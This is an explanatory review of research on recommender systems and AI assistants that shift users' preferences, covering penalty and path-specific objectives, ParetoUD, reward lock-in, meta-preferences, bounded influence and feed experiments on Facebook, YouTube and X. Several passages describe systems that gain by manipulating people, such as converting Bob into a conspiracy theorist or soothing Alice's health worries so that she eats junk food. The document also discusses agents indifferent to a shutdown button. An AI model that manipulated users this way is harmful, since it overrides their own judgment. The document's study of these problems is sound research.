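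*Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) uses real film data to initialize a simulation in which recommendations affect people's tendency to consume harmful content. Its recommenders combined a high click rate with low harm better than the alternatives did. With this approach, designers must specify beforehand which content is harmful, whereas the safe-shift method can flag a change that nobody thought to list.

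More recently, researchers have begun using language models as simulated users. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026), a language model writes a profile of each user from real purchases, then updates a second profile as recommendations arrive. Unlike users modeled as points on a circle, these users can react to text and explain their choices. But *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) found that in these simulators, a trait meant to control only how long a user browses also affects what she appears to like, which distorts measures of her satisfaction. An apparent preference shift might therefore come from the language model rather than the recommender.

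Because true preferences cannot be observed directly, Carroll and colleagues propose judging a model by how well it predicts behavior. The Netflix experiment shows that this check is feasible at a large scale. Krause and Oosterhuis's results show that passing it is not enough, because a model can predict choices well and still get the strength of preferences wrong.

A company could also use a good model of preference change to seek out shifts instead of penalizing them, by reversing the sign of the penalty. *Proactive Recommendation with Iterative Preference Guidance* (2024) describes recommenders that deliberately lead users toward chosen items. In its simulation, each click moves a user's preferences a fifth of the way toward the clicked item.

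### Is a random feed natural?

A random recommender still influences people, as it did in the simulations by Jiang and colleagues. Its feed also reflects the catalog. If four fifths of a site's articles are celebrity gossip, its "natural" readers will see mostly gossip, and a growing taste for gossip will count as safe under the penalty. Carroll and colleagues present random slates only as an approximation. The advantage of random slates is that the recommender no longer decides what users come to expect.

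Using initial preferences as the baseline avoids this problem but penalizes every change of mind. Suppose a series on housing has made a reader care about zoning. Her engagement with the next housing article would be 0.9 under her current preferences, but 0.1 under both her initial preferences and those she would have had with a random feed. A sports article would score 0.4 under all three. The equally weighted objective gives housing 1.1 and sport 1.2, so the recommender shows her sport, even though she now likes housing more than twice as much.

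*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* acknowledges that a system that maximized closeness to initial preferences would try to keep people's preferences from changing. It combines the baselines partly for this reason, but the housing example shows that a combination can still keep a reader from developing a new interest that both baselines lack. The paper also accepts that any list of safe shifts will be incomplete and will penalize some harmless recommenders. Designers who use the metrics only to decide which recommenders to investigate will lose some time to such mistakes, whereas a recommender trained on the metrics will act on every mistake.

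In the later paper that introduced Bob, Carroll and colleagues are more critical of both baselines. They describe Charlie, who endorses unhealthy thought patterns when he begins using a therapy chatbot. A chatbot trained on his initial preferences would encourage those patterns, even if he would later have questioned them. A natural-shift baseline would allow for his questioning, but a chatbot held to it would not be trained to help him do better than he would have alone.

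Scoring a system by people's initial preferences can also lead it to change those people. One example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man who wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant scored by his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there. The penalized objective can fail in the same way, because it rewards actions that a person's earlier self would have liked, whether or not those actions change the person.

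In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose capping preference shift. At each step, they measure the gap between the user's expected preferences under the system and under a baseline. They limit both the size of each gap and the sum of the gaps over time. A penalty would still allow any shift that raised engagement enough, whereas these limits hold regardless of engagement. The baseline can be chosen to suit the system's purpose. For an educational system, it might be the influence of a human tutor.

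The proposal has not been tested experimentally, and much depends on how designers measure the gap. It compares expected preferences, so a system equally likely to push a user 30 points to the left or 30 to the right would show no gap. Kanwal and Tran concede that doing nothing is a poor baseline for people whose existing preferences are part of the problem, as in addiction. As Carroll, Chan and colleagues argued in their paper on manipulation, any judgment that a shift is harmful involves values, and designers make that judgment in advance when they choose a baseline.

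### Requiring variety instead

A designer who doubts that anyone can estimate preferences could restrict what people consume, which the logs do record. Agarwal and Brown (2022), in *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*, study a recommender that has to keep a user's consumption varied while it earns as much reward as it can. Their measure of variety is entropy:

H = −Σ vᵢ log vᵢ

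where vᵢ is the share of item i among everything the user has chosen so far. The recommender has to keep H above a minimum c. For a reader of ten topics, H is 2.30 if she reads all of them equally. It is 1.79 if half her reading is sport and the rest is evenly spread, and 0.54 if nine tenths is sport. A minimum of 1.5 would allow the second reader's habits but not the third's.

In this model, the recommender offers a menu of k items out of n at each step, and the user picks one with probability proportional to her current score for it. Her scores depend on her past choices in a way that the recommender must learn. It begins with menus that keep her history close to an even mix and estimates how her scores respond. It then uses those estimates to choose profitable menus that satisfy the constraint.

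Agarwal and Brown prove that the regret of their algorithm grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds. The average regret per round therefore shrinks toward zero, but making it ten times smaller takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. Regret is measured against the best mix of items that the recommender could get the user to choose whatever her history, which excludes mixes that become possible only after the recommender has changed her. Agarwal and Brown also show that no algorithm, even with an exact model of her preferences, can guarantee sublinear regret against the best fixed mix of menus, because the best long-run reward may require an early commitment that the algorithm cannot undo.

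The result holds only if the user always keeps some minimum willingness to choose every item, and if her behavior near an even mix reveals how she would behave at any other mix. Some flexible families of polynomial models meet the second condition, but common neural networks do not. Without it, the number of rounds needed to learn a user's preferences can grow exponentially with the number of different histories the recommender has to test. The paper proves theorems and reports no experiments on users.

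It argues that variety can help the recommender as well as the user. If a user's consumption narrows to one kind of content, it may be hard to interest her in anything else when that content stops being profitable. Keeping her consumption varied preserves the recommender's options and makes the learning problem manageable. By contrast, Carroll and colleagues' penalty reduced engagement in their simulation by almost a third.

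An entropy constraint is also easier to check, because an auditor can calculate it from the logs without assuming a choice rule or estimating a counterfactual. But it restricts what people consume, not how their preferences change. It would force variety on a reader who only ever wanted to read about chess, and it would let a recommender replace one broad set of tastes with another. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the recommender polarized users by showing them posts from the opposing side, and a diversity requirement would have added to its incentive to do so.

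## Can the objective be changed so that influencing people earns nothing?

The penalized recommender in the previous section could still gain by changing its users, because a third of its score came from how well items suited their changed preferences. In a 2022 paper, Farquhar and colleagues propose removing that gain altogether with a *path-specific objective*, which counts an action's effect on reward only along causal paths the designers have chosen. On the news site, it would score each recommendation as though readers' tastes had developed without the recommender's influence.

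### States that are hard to reward and easy to harm

The method is meant for a *delicate state*, a part of the world that is both subtle and manipulable. A state is *subtle* if a reward for it is hard to write. People's political views are subtle because there may be no defensible ranking of them, or because nobody trusts the designers to write one down. A share price can be subtle because the law may forbid traders from deliberately moving it. A state is *manipulable* if deliberate influence on it can easily do harm.

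Leaving a delicate state, such as readers' tastes, out of the reward doesn't remove the incentive to change it. A recommender rewarded only for clicks can still gain by changing readers' tastes, because tastes affect clicks.

Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that side effects of actions aimed at something else are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a state that is both manipulable and stable to a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press the right spots but stays shut if you fumble with it or even use it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, because most people can think for themselves and many influences pull them in different directions, but they do not test this hypothesis.

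### How the score works

The method divides the state of the world into a delicate part, Z, and everything else, S. Designers choose a default action ā, and the two kinds of objective then score an action a as follows:

ordinary score of a = expected total reward if Z develops as it would after a

path-specific score of a = expected total reward if Z develops as it would after ā

In both cases S responds to a, and the system assumes it will follow its current policy at later steps. In the second score, Z follows the same course whatever a is, so no action can raise its path-specific score by changing Z. The system therefore has no instrumental control incentive over Z.

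In the earlier example of cat and panda posts, an ordinary recommender shows pandas because reading the first panda post makes the user click on all the later ones. If the recommender is instead scored as though her opinion of pandas never changes, cat posts score higher. It then shows cats, as a comment on *Counterfactual control incentives* explains, and the site gets about half as many clicks.

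MONA, which Farquhar and colleagues developed later, removes the incentive to control anything that matters only after the current step. A path-specific objective removes only the incentive to control the delicate state Z, so a recommender with this kind of objective could still plan months ahead to win readers' loyalty, as long as loyalty is not part of Z.

### Ice cream and a person in the way

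Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is standing on the short path, and the agent can barge that person into a river:

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Reward of 1 | Reward of 1 |
| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Reward of 10 |
| Barge | The person falls into the river | Nothing happens |

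An ordinary agent barges the person off the short path, takes that path and gets a reward of 10. The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate and scores its plans as though the person stayed on the path. Under this scoring, the short path gives no reward even after barging, so the agent takes the long path and gets a reward of 1.

Farquhar and colleagues judged the two agents by an "oracle" return that subtracts 11 for barging. The ordinary agent gets 10 − 11 = −1 by this measure and the path-specific agent gets 1, although its training never included the penalty. Designers could add the penalty to the reward in a world this simple, but the method is meant for states where they would not know what penalty to write.

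If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the path-specific agent does take the short path, because the default is now that the person stays in the water. Farquhar and colleagues also tested an agent that acts at random a tenth of the time. It sometimes barged by mistake and then collected the 10, so it averaged 1.43 in reward and 0.9 under the oracle return. They consider this flexibility desirable in many cases, but it also lets an agent benefit from its own accidents. A recommender that accidentally turned general readers into sports fans would then serve them as sports fans, if it took their current tastes as the default.

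### Choosing the default course

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to set the default:

- **Policy baseline.** Designers choose a policy they trust and simulate how the delicate state would develop under it. This is the most principled option, but it requires a good simulation of the whole system.
- **State baseline.** Designers write a rule for how the delicate state usually develops, without simulating a policy.
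- **Fixed state.** The score assumes that the delicate state stays as it is. This suits a state that designers can record and expect to change little.

The default must not depend on the action being scored, even indirectly, or the incentive to influence people returns. If the default followed the action's real effects, the objective would be ordinary reinforcement learning again. An inaccurate default is less serious, because it makes the scores less accurate without restoring the incentive.

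Estimating the score for real people is harder than choosing a default. Suppose the site shows a reader an article on housing and she clicks on it. Her click helps the recommender choose her next article, and the designers want the score to include that benefit. But reading the article may also change her interests, and they want to exclude that effect. To score the recommendation, they need to know how she would respond next if her click were recorded but her interests were as if she had never seen the article. No experiment can create those conditions for a real reader.

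Farquhar and colleagues cite a theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl to show that experiments cannot identify these effects beyond a single time step. Designers can calculate the effects in a simulation, where they control both the record and the interests, or estimate them by making further assumptions. To work with real readers, the method therefore needs a model of how preferences change, as the penalty in the previous section did.

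### Earlier proposals as special cases

Some older proposals amount to particular choices of default. Everitt and colleagues suggested a *frozen preference model*, in which the designers learn a model of a user's preferences, stop updating it, and reward the recommender for the clicks the model predicts. This is a path-specific objective with a fixed state. According to the comment about cats and pandas, such a model is hard to build from click data because the posts a user has already seen may have changed her opinions. Designers could train the model on only one post per user, but they would lose most of their data.

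Context swapping, the remedy that Krueger and colleagues tested, resembles a policy baseline. A learner that moves between copies of the environment works with users whom other learners have influenced. But it eventually returns to each copy, so the incentive weakens but does not disappear. The copies also drift apart, whereas a proper baseline would restart from the learner's current situation at each decision.

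Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, helped to formalize Chris Olah's idea of an AI system that pursues a goal but ignores any effect its actions have through one chosen channel. One use is to stop a system from trying to influence whether people press its shutdown button. *Human Control* (2023) describes a similar idea, "causal indifference", in which an agent prepares for a possible shutdown instruction without trying to make one more or less likely. The paper classes this as a special case of a path-specific objective.

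A comment on Taylor's post shows that an agent of this kind can ignore useful evidence. A coin lands heads or tails, the agent makes a paperclip or a staple, and then someone presses a button only if the coin landed heads. A paperclip earns 3 if the button is pressed, and a staple earns 2 if it is not. An agent that made a paperclip on heads and a staple on tails would average 2.5. Taylor's agent assumes a 50 percent chance of a press whatever the coin shows, so it always makes paperclips and averages 1.5. A default that starts from the current situation, including the coin, would avoid this particular mistake.

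### The news simulation again

Farquhar and colleagues reran Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site with 100 random seeds. They treated readers' interests as delicate, and readers' loyalty and the resulting mix of visitors as ordinary. They changed the score the outer loop used to select recommenders so that it no longer depended on how a recommender had changed its readers' interests. One version of the score used readers' original interests, another used the interests they would have had with random recommendations, and a third assumed that each type of reader came to like its favorite topic slightly more at every step.

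All three versions reduced the drift in interests by similar amounts, though the random-recommendation baseline reduced it slightly more. Accuracy was about the same as without the change, and training took less than 15 percent longer. Context swapping seemed to work well at first because it slowed learning, but it later made the recommenders more accurate and eventually led to more drift.

None of the methods stopped the drift. Even random recommendations caused some, because the simulated readers become more interested in whatever they see. Their interests change faster when they keep seeing the same topic, and an accurate recommender will keep showing it to them. A recommender in this simulation can therefore change readers' interests a great deal without any incentive to do so.

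Something similar could happen outside a simulation. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a user who, given her current views, is most interested in content that would radicalize her. A recommender that only tried to interest her would still radicalize her. They point out that stability seems hard to prove, though a single bad example can show that a state is unstable. Carroll and colleagues are more pessimistic. They think many real domains are unstable, and cite this simulation as an example.

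Loyalty changed by about the same amount under every method. Farquhar and colleagues intended this, because they consider it fair for a site to win loyalty by serving people well. But it also means a news site using this design could still gain by driving away general readers, since that changes who visits and not what any reader likes. To remove this incentive, the designers would have to treat the readership as delicate too. Farquhar and colleagues call the choice of what to protect "a complicated ethical decision".

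### Whose judgment should count?

A path-specific objective can also harm people through the preferences it uses to score actions. The previous section described a man who wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. He would keep this ambition if nobody intervened, so the objective scores every action by it. An assistant with this objective would gain by making him a poet and would lose nothing when he became miserable. It would have no incentive to change his preferences, but it would have an incentive to change his life, which would then change his preferences.

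Carroll and colleagues compare eight types of objective. One type judges a system by people's natural preferences, and they include path-specific objectives in it. The table gives the best policy under each objective in four of their examples. Bob and Diana are from the section on myopia, where a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and nudge Diana to exercise. Both start in their original state, and the reader in the clickbait column still trusts the site. Where several policies tie, the table lists the least desirable one, as Carroll and colleagues do.

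| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Converts Bob | Makes Derek a poet | Shows clickbait | Nudges Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Yes | No | At the last step | Yes |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have been without the system | No | Yes | Yes | No |
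| Myopic reward | The person now, for one step only | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Privileged reward | A version of the person that designers choose | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but her preferences must develop as they would have without the system | No | No | No | No |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person that the system could bring about | No | No | No | No |

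The first six objectives all permit unwanted influence in some cases. Final reward gives a system the most freedom to influence the person, because the person's earlier views don't count. Privileged reward works if the designers pick the right version of the person, but deciding which version is right is the problem they were trying to solve. Even a sensible choice can go wrong, as when Derek's ambition leads the assistant to make him unhappy.

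Having Bob's original self object more strongly would not fix real-time reward, because both versions of Bob could exaggerate their ratings. If the original Bob expects to spend a hundred steps as a conspiracy theorist, he could rate the first video at −10,000 instead of −100. The converted Bob could then raise his own ratings to justify the conversion, and neither would have a reason to stop. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting between two versions of the same person.

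The last two objectives avoid the harms in the table by forbidding almost everything. Under constrained real-time reward, the system may not change how a person's preferences develop, even for the better. *ParetoUD* is more flexible, but it still allows a policy only if every version of the person that the system could bring about would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it selects one for which no other passing policy would be rated higher by one version without being rated lower by another.

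Any version of the person can veto a change. The tired Diana dislikes nudges, so the trainer leaves her on the couch. ParetoUD permits influence in only one of Carroll and colleagues' five examples. In that example, a man drinks too little water, and the system makes him more anxious about dehydration so that he drinks more. Even here, they are unsure whether the result is desirable. Kanwal and Tran object that doing nothing always passes the test, so ParetoUD would often recommend it. Carroll and colleagues accept that their criterion is conservative, but suggest that if only doing nothing passes, designers should consider whether to build the system.

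The columns for Bob and Diana are identical because the two examples use the same numbers. An objective that depends only on those numbers cannot reward nudging Diana without equally rewarding nudging Bob, however the designers combine the rewards. To treat the two cases differently, the designers need further information about the people or the influence.

### Reward lock-in

Initial reward can lead a system to keep someone's preferences from changing as they otherwise would, even though this objective looks like the safest of the eight because later changes in preferences cannot affect the score. Carroll and colleagues call this effect *reward lock-in*, adapting the term from discussions of "value lock-in", the worry that advanced AI could fix the values of a whole society.

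Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the designers learn his preferences. If he later returns to his natural state and wants the conspiracy videos to stop, the system will still score them highly, so it does best by converting him again. Asking him for his preferences every month would not necessarily help, because he will keep asking for conspiracy videos as long as the system keeps him converted. A frozen preference model carries the same risk if it starts from preferences that an earlier system has distorted.

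Carroll and colleagues also describe lock-in in a cooking game, where a robot helps a person make soup. She cares about the score and at first enjoys only delivering plates, but doing any task makes her enjoy it more. When she passes some onions, she could easily help the team by carrying one to the pot, but she would then come to enjoy handling onions and deliver fewer plates. This would be a loss by her initial preferences, so the robot gains by blocking her way to the onions.

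### Asking people how they want to change

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that causal analysis alone cannot separate welcome changes in preferences from unwelcome ones. They propose using *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about one's own preferences, to tell them apart. For example, someone may enjoy a film but wish she didn't, or dislike exercise but wish she liked it.

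The eight objectives lack this kind of information. When tired, Diana might say she wishes she liked exercise, but Bob in his natural state probably wouldn't say he wishes he believed in conspiracies. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot represent such wishes directly, because its reward functions rate actions, not changes from one reward function to another.

Meta-preferences also point to a drawback of path-specific objectives. Suppose a reader has a 10 percent chance of clicking on an opera review and a 40 percent chance of clicking on a sports story, but would like to learn to enjoy opera. A recommender that scores everything by her current tastes will keep showing her sports stories. It has no incentive to stop her tastes from changing, but it also gets no reward for helping her change them. Ashton and Franklin count this as a harm too, since it can trap people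 in preferences they do not want.

People also care about how their preferences change. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) calls these concerns *preference-change preferences*. Someone may be happy to acquire a political opinion by reading arguments but object to acquiring it through subliminal messages. Franklin and colleagues think manipulation is wrong partly because people cannot properly understand why they have the preferences it produces.

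Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could tell a user how an item is likely to change her and ask for her consent before showing it. Film ratings similarly warn viewers about content. The recommender could also tell her what it has inferred about her tastes, such as a love of 1970s musicals, and let her reject the inference. The second idea seems easier to apply, because informed consent requires an accurate prediction of how each item will change each person, which nobody yet knows how to make.

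Meta-preferences are also hard to learn from behavior, because a click on a guilty pleasure looks the same as any other click. The alternative is to ask people, but Ashton and Franklin note that answers can be inaccurate and can depend on the question's wording. It is also unclear how much weight to give the answers. Franklin and colleagues write that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference, but they give no rule for balancing the two.

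Carroll and colleagues illustrate this conflict with Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. Some time afterward, she tells it to forget what she said and order her fast food. The first request is a meta-preference about the second, but she may have good reasons for changing her mind.

The most serious objection is that a system can change meta-preferences too. In a variant of the example, the assistant is trained to increase Alice's future satisfaction, and it learns that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating junk food without guilt. Her meta-preference no longer conflicts with what she eats, so a system that checked only her current wishes would find nothing wrong. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could get around their safeguard this way. They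 argue that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but leave open how easily a recommender could change them.

### Setting limits on influence

In Kanwal and Tran's "Constructive Alignment" proposal, designers set limits that the system must respect while it tries to serve the user. One limit, *bounded influence*, caps preference shifts at each step and in total, as described in the previous section. Unlike ParetoUD, it allows some influence even if one version of the person would object. Unlike a path-specific objective, it also restricts changes that the system causes by accident.

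Because the cap applies to expected preferences, it lets opposite shifts cancel out and also permits a large shift if its probability is low enough. Suppose 0 represents Bob in his natural state, 1 represents Bob as a conspiracy theorist, and the cap is 0.2 per step. Converting Bob for certain would exceed the cap, but converting him with a probability of 20 percent would not, as long as the total over time was also within the limit. A recommender that did this to a million people like Bob would completely convert about 200,000 of them.

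Kanwal and Tran propose four further constraints:

- **Inner coherence.** The system should not create too much conflict between a person's immediate wants and her longer-term goals, identity or values.
- **Reflective endorsement.** The person should not, looking back from the end of the period, wish that things had gone differently.
- **Epistemic integrity.** The system should not be expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape her preferences.
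- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as final reward, because a converted Bob would approve of his conversion. Epistemic integrity does better because it considers whether Bob's beliefs are true. It would rule out feeding Bob false conspiracy theories but allow the trainer to nudge Diana, a distinction that none of the eight objectives can make from the rewards alone. But someone has to decide what counts as a factual error, and Kanwal and Tran advise caution where reliable evidence is limited. The constraint also does little to prevent changes of taste that involve no false belief, such as a growing appetite for celebrity gossip.

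Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure these quantities and how strict the limits should be. They suggest that the requirements should grow with a system's influence, so a tool with brief, minor effects could have much simpler safeguards than a companion that someone talks to every day.

They call their five constraints "meta-preferences", a term they take from Franklin and colleagues, but they mean limits that designers set in advance, whereas Ashton and Franklin want each person to supply their own. A recommender cannot loosen a designer's limit by persuading its users, which protects someone like Alice. But the same limit would slow the system down even when a smoker wants it to change his habits as fast as possible, unless the designers had anticipated his case and chosen a different baseline for him.

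## Have deployed recommender systems made people more predictable?

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell argues that recommender systems have greatly changed their users. He writes that social media algorithms are typically designed to maximize clicks, and that the way to do this is to change users' preferences so that users become more predictable, rather than to show them what they already like. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

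For this to be right, companies must train or select recommenders for what users do later, not only for the next click. The recommenders must also change what users like in ways that make them easier to predict. Finally, training must have favored this behavior because it made users easier to predict. An accidental side effect would look the same from outside.

A skeptic can accept that a sufficiently capable system would behave this way and still doubt that current systems do. Changing people is hard, and any gain from it may be tiny compared with the gain from learning what they already like. A recommender can also get many later clicks without changing what someone wants, by introducing her to a channel she had never heard of.

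Companies have published a lot about long-term optimization, and researchers have run large experiments on political attitudes. But hardly anyone has measured whether deployed recommenders make people more predictable, or checked why a deployed recommender behaves as it does.

### How far ahead recommenders plan

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls a YouTube recommender from 2019 the cleanest public example of a reinforcement learning result in a production system, but adds that the learned policy did not run the whole recommender. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) also reported a live test on YouTube. The site's existing policy, which the paper calls myopic, scored videos by their immediate expected engagement. The test policy instead maximized total engagement over a fixed number of days.

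YouTube has since put long-term optimization into regular use. In *Learned Ranking Function*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) describe a system that YouTube launched on the page where people watch videos, then on its home page and in Shorts. For each video, the system estimates the chance that a user who looks at it will click, the chance that she will leave the page, and the *lift*, which is how much more reward follows a click than follows her leaving. With a single objective, it ranks videos by

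score = click chance ÷ (click chance + leaving chance) × lift

Suppose a comedy clip has a 20 percent chance of a click, a 20 percent chance of losing the user, and a lift of 4. Its score is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.2) × 4 = 2. The first episode of a long series has a 10 percent chance of a click, a 30 percent chance of losing the user, and a lift of 12, so its score is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) × 12 = 3. The episode ranks higher even though the user is less likely to click on it. The reward measures users' satisfaction with what they watch, and the system trains on their activity over the past few days. It can therefore credit a video with effects that appear within days, but not with effects that take a year.

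Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, has tested a recommender system that tries to learn the long-run value of bringing a viewer and a creator together. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that the company ran it for a fifth of the users of a live-streaming feed, over 20 million people, from July to October 2024. The company then tried it on its short-video feed, where weekly retention rose by 0.021 percent. *RecoMind* (2025) compared reinforcement learning with a one-step policy on 40 million users of a video platform. Reinforcement learning led to 15.81 percent more watches of at least 10 seconds, but this system plans only within a single session.

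Other companies look ahead less directly. Pinterest's engineers say in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) that retention itself is difficult to optimize, so they train on earlier signs of it, such as whether one image leads the user to others. X does not appear to plan at all when it scores a post. According to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), the code X published in 2023 predicts how likely the user is to react in various ways and adds up the predictions, with a weight of 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. X published a new version in January 2026. The trade publication PPC Land reported that this version replaced all hand-designed features with a model that learns from users' engagement history. It still adds up weighted predictions, although X cut the weight of a reply to 5 in August 2026.

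Even a company that uses reinforcement learning may not be optimizing for the long term. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), who work mainly at the Russian company VK, write in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* that companies still typically optimize recommenders for immediate feedback, and that some well-known systems use reinforcement learning only to match another model's scores. So some of the world's largest recommenders do the kind of planning that Russell's claim requires, but often over no more than a session or a few days.

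### Experiments that change the feed

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the usual ranked feed with a reverse chronological one for some consenting users of Facebook and Instagram. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) report in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* that these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more untrustworthy content. Over three months, the change had no significant effect on their political knowledge, their polarization on issues, or their *affective polarization* (how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other).

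A second experiment from the same project kept the ranking but showed people less from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, studied 23,377 users for three months. Like-minded sources supplied 36 percent of what treated users saw, compared with 54 percent for the control group. None of eight measures of attitudes changed detectably, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. An effect of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

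Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested YouTube's recommendations in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built an imitation of the site and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In three of these, participants watched up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After the first video, they chose each one from four recommendations. For some participants, three of the four took the same side as the video they had just watched, and for others, two took each side. The sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

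The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Compared with balanced recommendations, they lowered the share of liberal videos that conservatives watched by 12 percentage points and raised the share that liberals watched by 6 points. But choosing at random from the slanted menus would have produced a difference of about 12 points, so the participants' preferences may not have changed. Policy attitudes shifted significantly in only two comparisons of slanted with balanced recommendations, by 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Liu and colleagues also analyzed transcripts of videos from YouTube's actual recommendations. The recommendations did not grow more extreme from one video to the next, and those that followed extreme videos were slightly more moderate.

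The best evidence that a commercial algorithm has changed attitudes comes from an experiment on X. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Among the roughly 1,200 who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed moved an index of views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25 percent of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Party loyalty and affective polarization did not change.

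Switching off the algorithmic feed changed none of these views among the roughly 3,800 people already using it. Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the accounts that people follow. The algorithm led its new users to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still reach them in a chronological feed. But the two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment, so they may also differ in ways the researchers could not measure.

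Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) went further and designed five new rankings. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, a browser extension altered what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X during a six-month experiment around the 2024 election. One ranking promoted posts that both Republicans and Democrats would probably find valuable, and another added news from credible sources. Together, the five reduced affective polarization by 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. In recent decades, that gap has widened by an average of 0.6 points a year. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so the same rankings might have a larger effect if they also covered phones.

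This result supports Russell's view that ranking can change people, since the rankings here were designed to change them and did. But it casts doubt on the idea that polarizing people always increases engagement. The new rankings reduced time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2, but increased time on X by 0.32. On X, at least, a company seeking more engagement could have chosen rankings that made users less polarized.

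### Why short experiments leave long-term effects open

If a feed moved its users by 0.03 standard deviations every three months, Nyhan and colleagues could not have detected the shift in their experiment, but it would reach 0.6 standard deviations after five years if the pace held. The shift might instead level off early. Stray and colleagues suspect that the effect they found had done so, because people seem to adjust to platform changes within about three months.

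Most participants in these experiments had also been using the platforms for a long time. If an algorithm has its main effect in the first few months, taking it away from experienced users will have little measurable effect, as happened on X. This possibility weakens the Meta results as evidence that the algorithms never had an effect. Liu and colleagues likewise say that YouTube may have radicalized people before the company changed its recommendations.

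An experiment on a small share of users also cannot show how an algorithm changes what everyone else posts. If a ranking favors angry posts, authors may write more of them, and people with a chronological feed will see those posts too. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* raises this problem about the Meta experiments. In its own study of Twitter, people who had just read tweets chosen for engagement felt warmer toward their own political side and colder toward the other than people who had read tweets in chronological order. The paper does not establish whether these feelings last.

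Experiments lasting a few weeks or months can't rule out the gradual change that Russell describes. But that doesn't make large long-term effects likely, and skeptics can fairly point out that nobody has observed them.

### Changes in what people consume

Political attitudes are also only a small part of what a recommender might change. It could make someone very predictable by turning her into a devoted fan of baking shows, and a survey about political parties would not detect that change.

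Some studies have looked for narrowing in what people consume. *Analysis and Modeling of Behavioral Changes in a News Service* (2018) followed 1,037 people who had recently joined a news service. The entropy of their reading across groups of articles fell from 0.718 in early June to 0.619 in mid-July. The paper attributes this partly to recommendation, but it compares the same people at two dates, so the fall may also reflect new readers looking around at first and then settling on what they like.

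Experiments with a comparison group give mixed results on whether recommenders narrow what each person chooses. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes one in which personalized podcast recommendations made each person's listening less varied but increased the variety across all listeners. This can happen if one person moves toward history podcasts and another toward comedy. The survey also describes recommenders that did the opposite, leading each shopper to buy a wider range of products while total sales became more concentrated.

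A change in someone's behavior may not reflect a change in her tastes. In an experiment described in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), researchers told some participants that the algorithm used their likes and others that it used the time they spent on each item. The algorithm was the same for everyone, but participants behaved very differently depending on what they had heard. A reader who enjoys celebrity gossip might likewise stop clicking on it to keep it out of her feed, which would look like a change in taste in the logs.

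### Measuring predictability itself

Russell's central claim is about predictability, but *Limits of Predictability in Top-N Recommendation* (2023) found "only a tiny amount of work" on how predictable recommender users are. It cites Krumme's finding that people's shopping is easier to predict in the long run than in the short run, because they keep returning to the same merchants. This habit would produce the same pattern even if nobody used a recommender.

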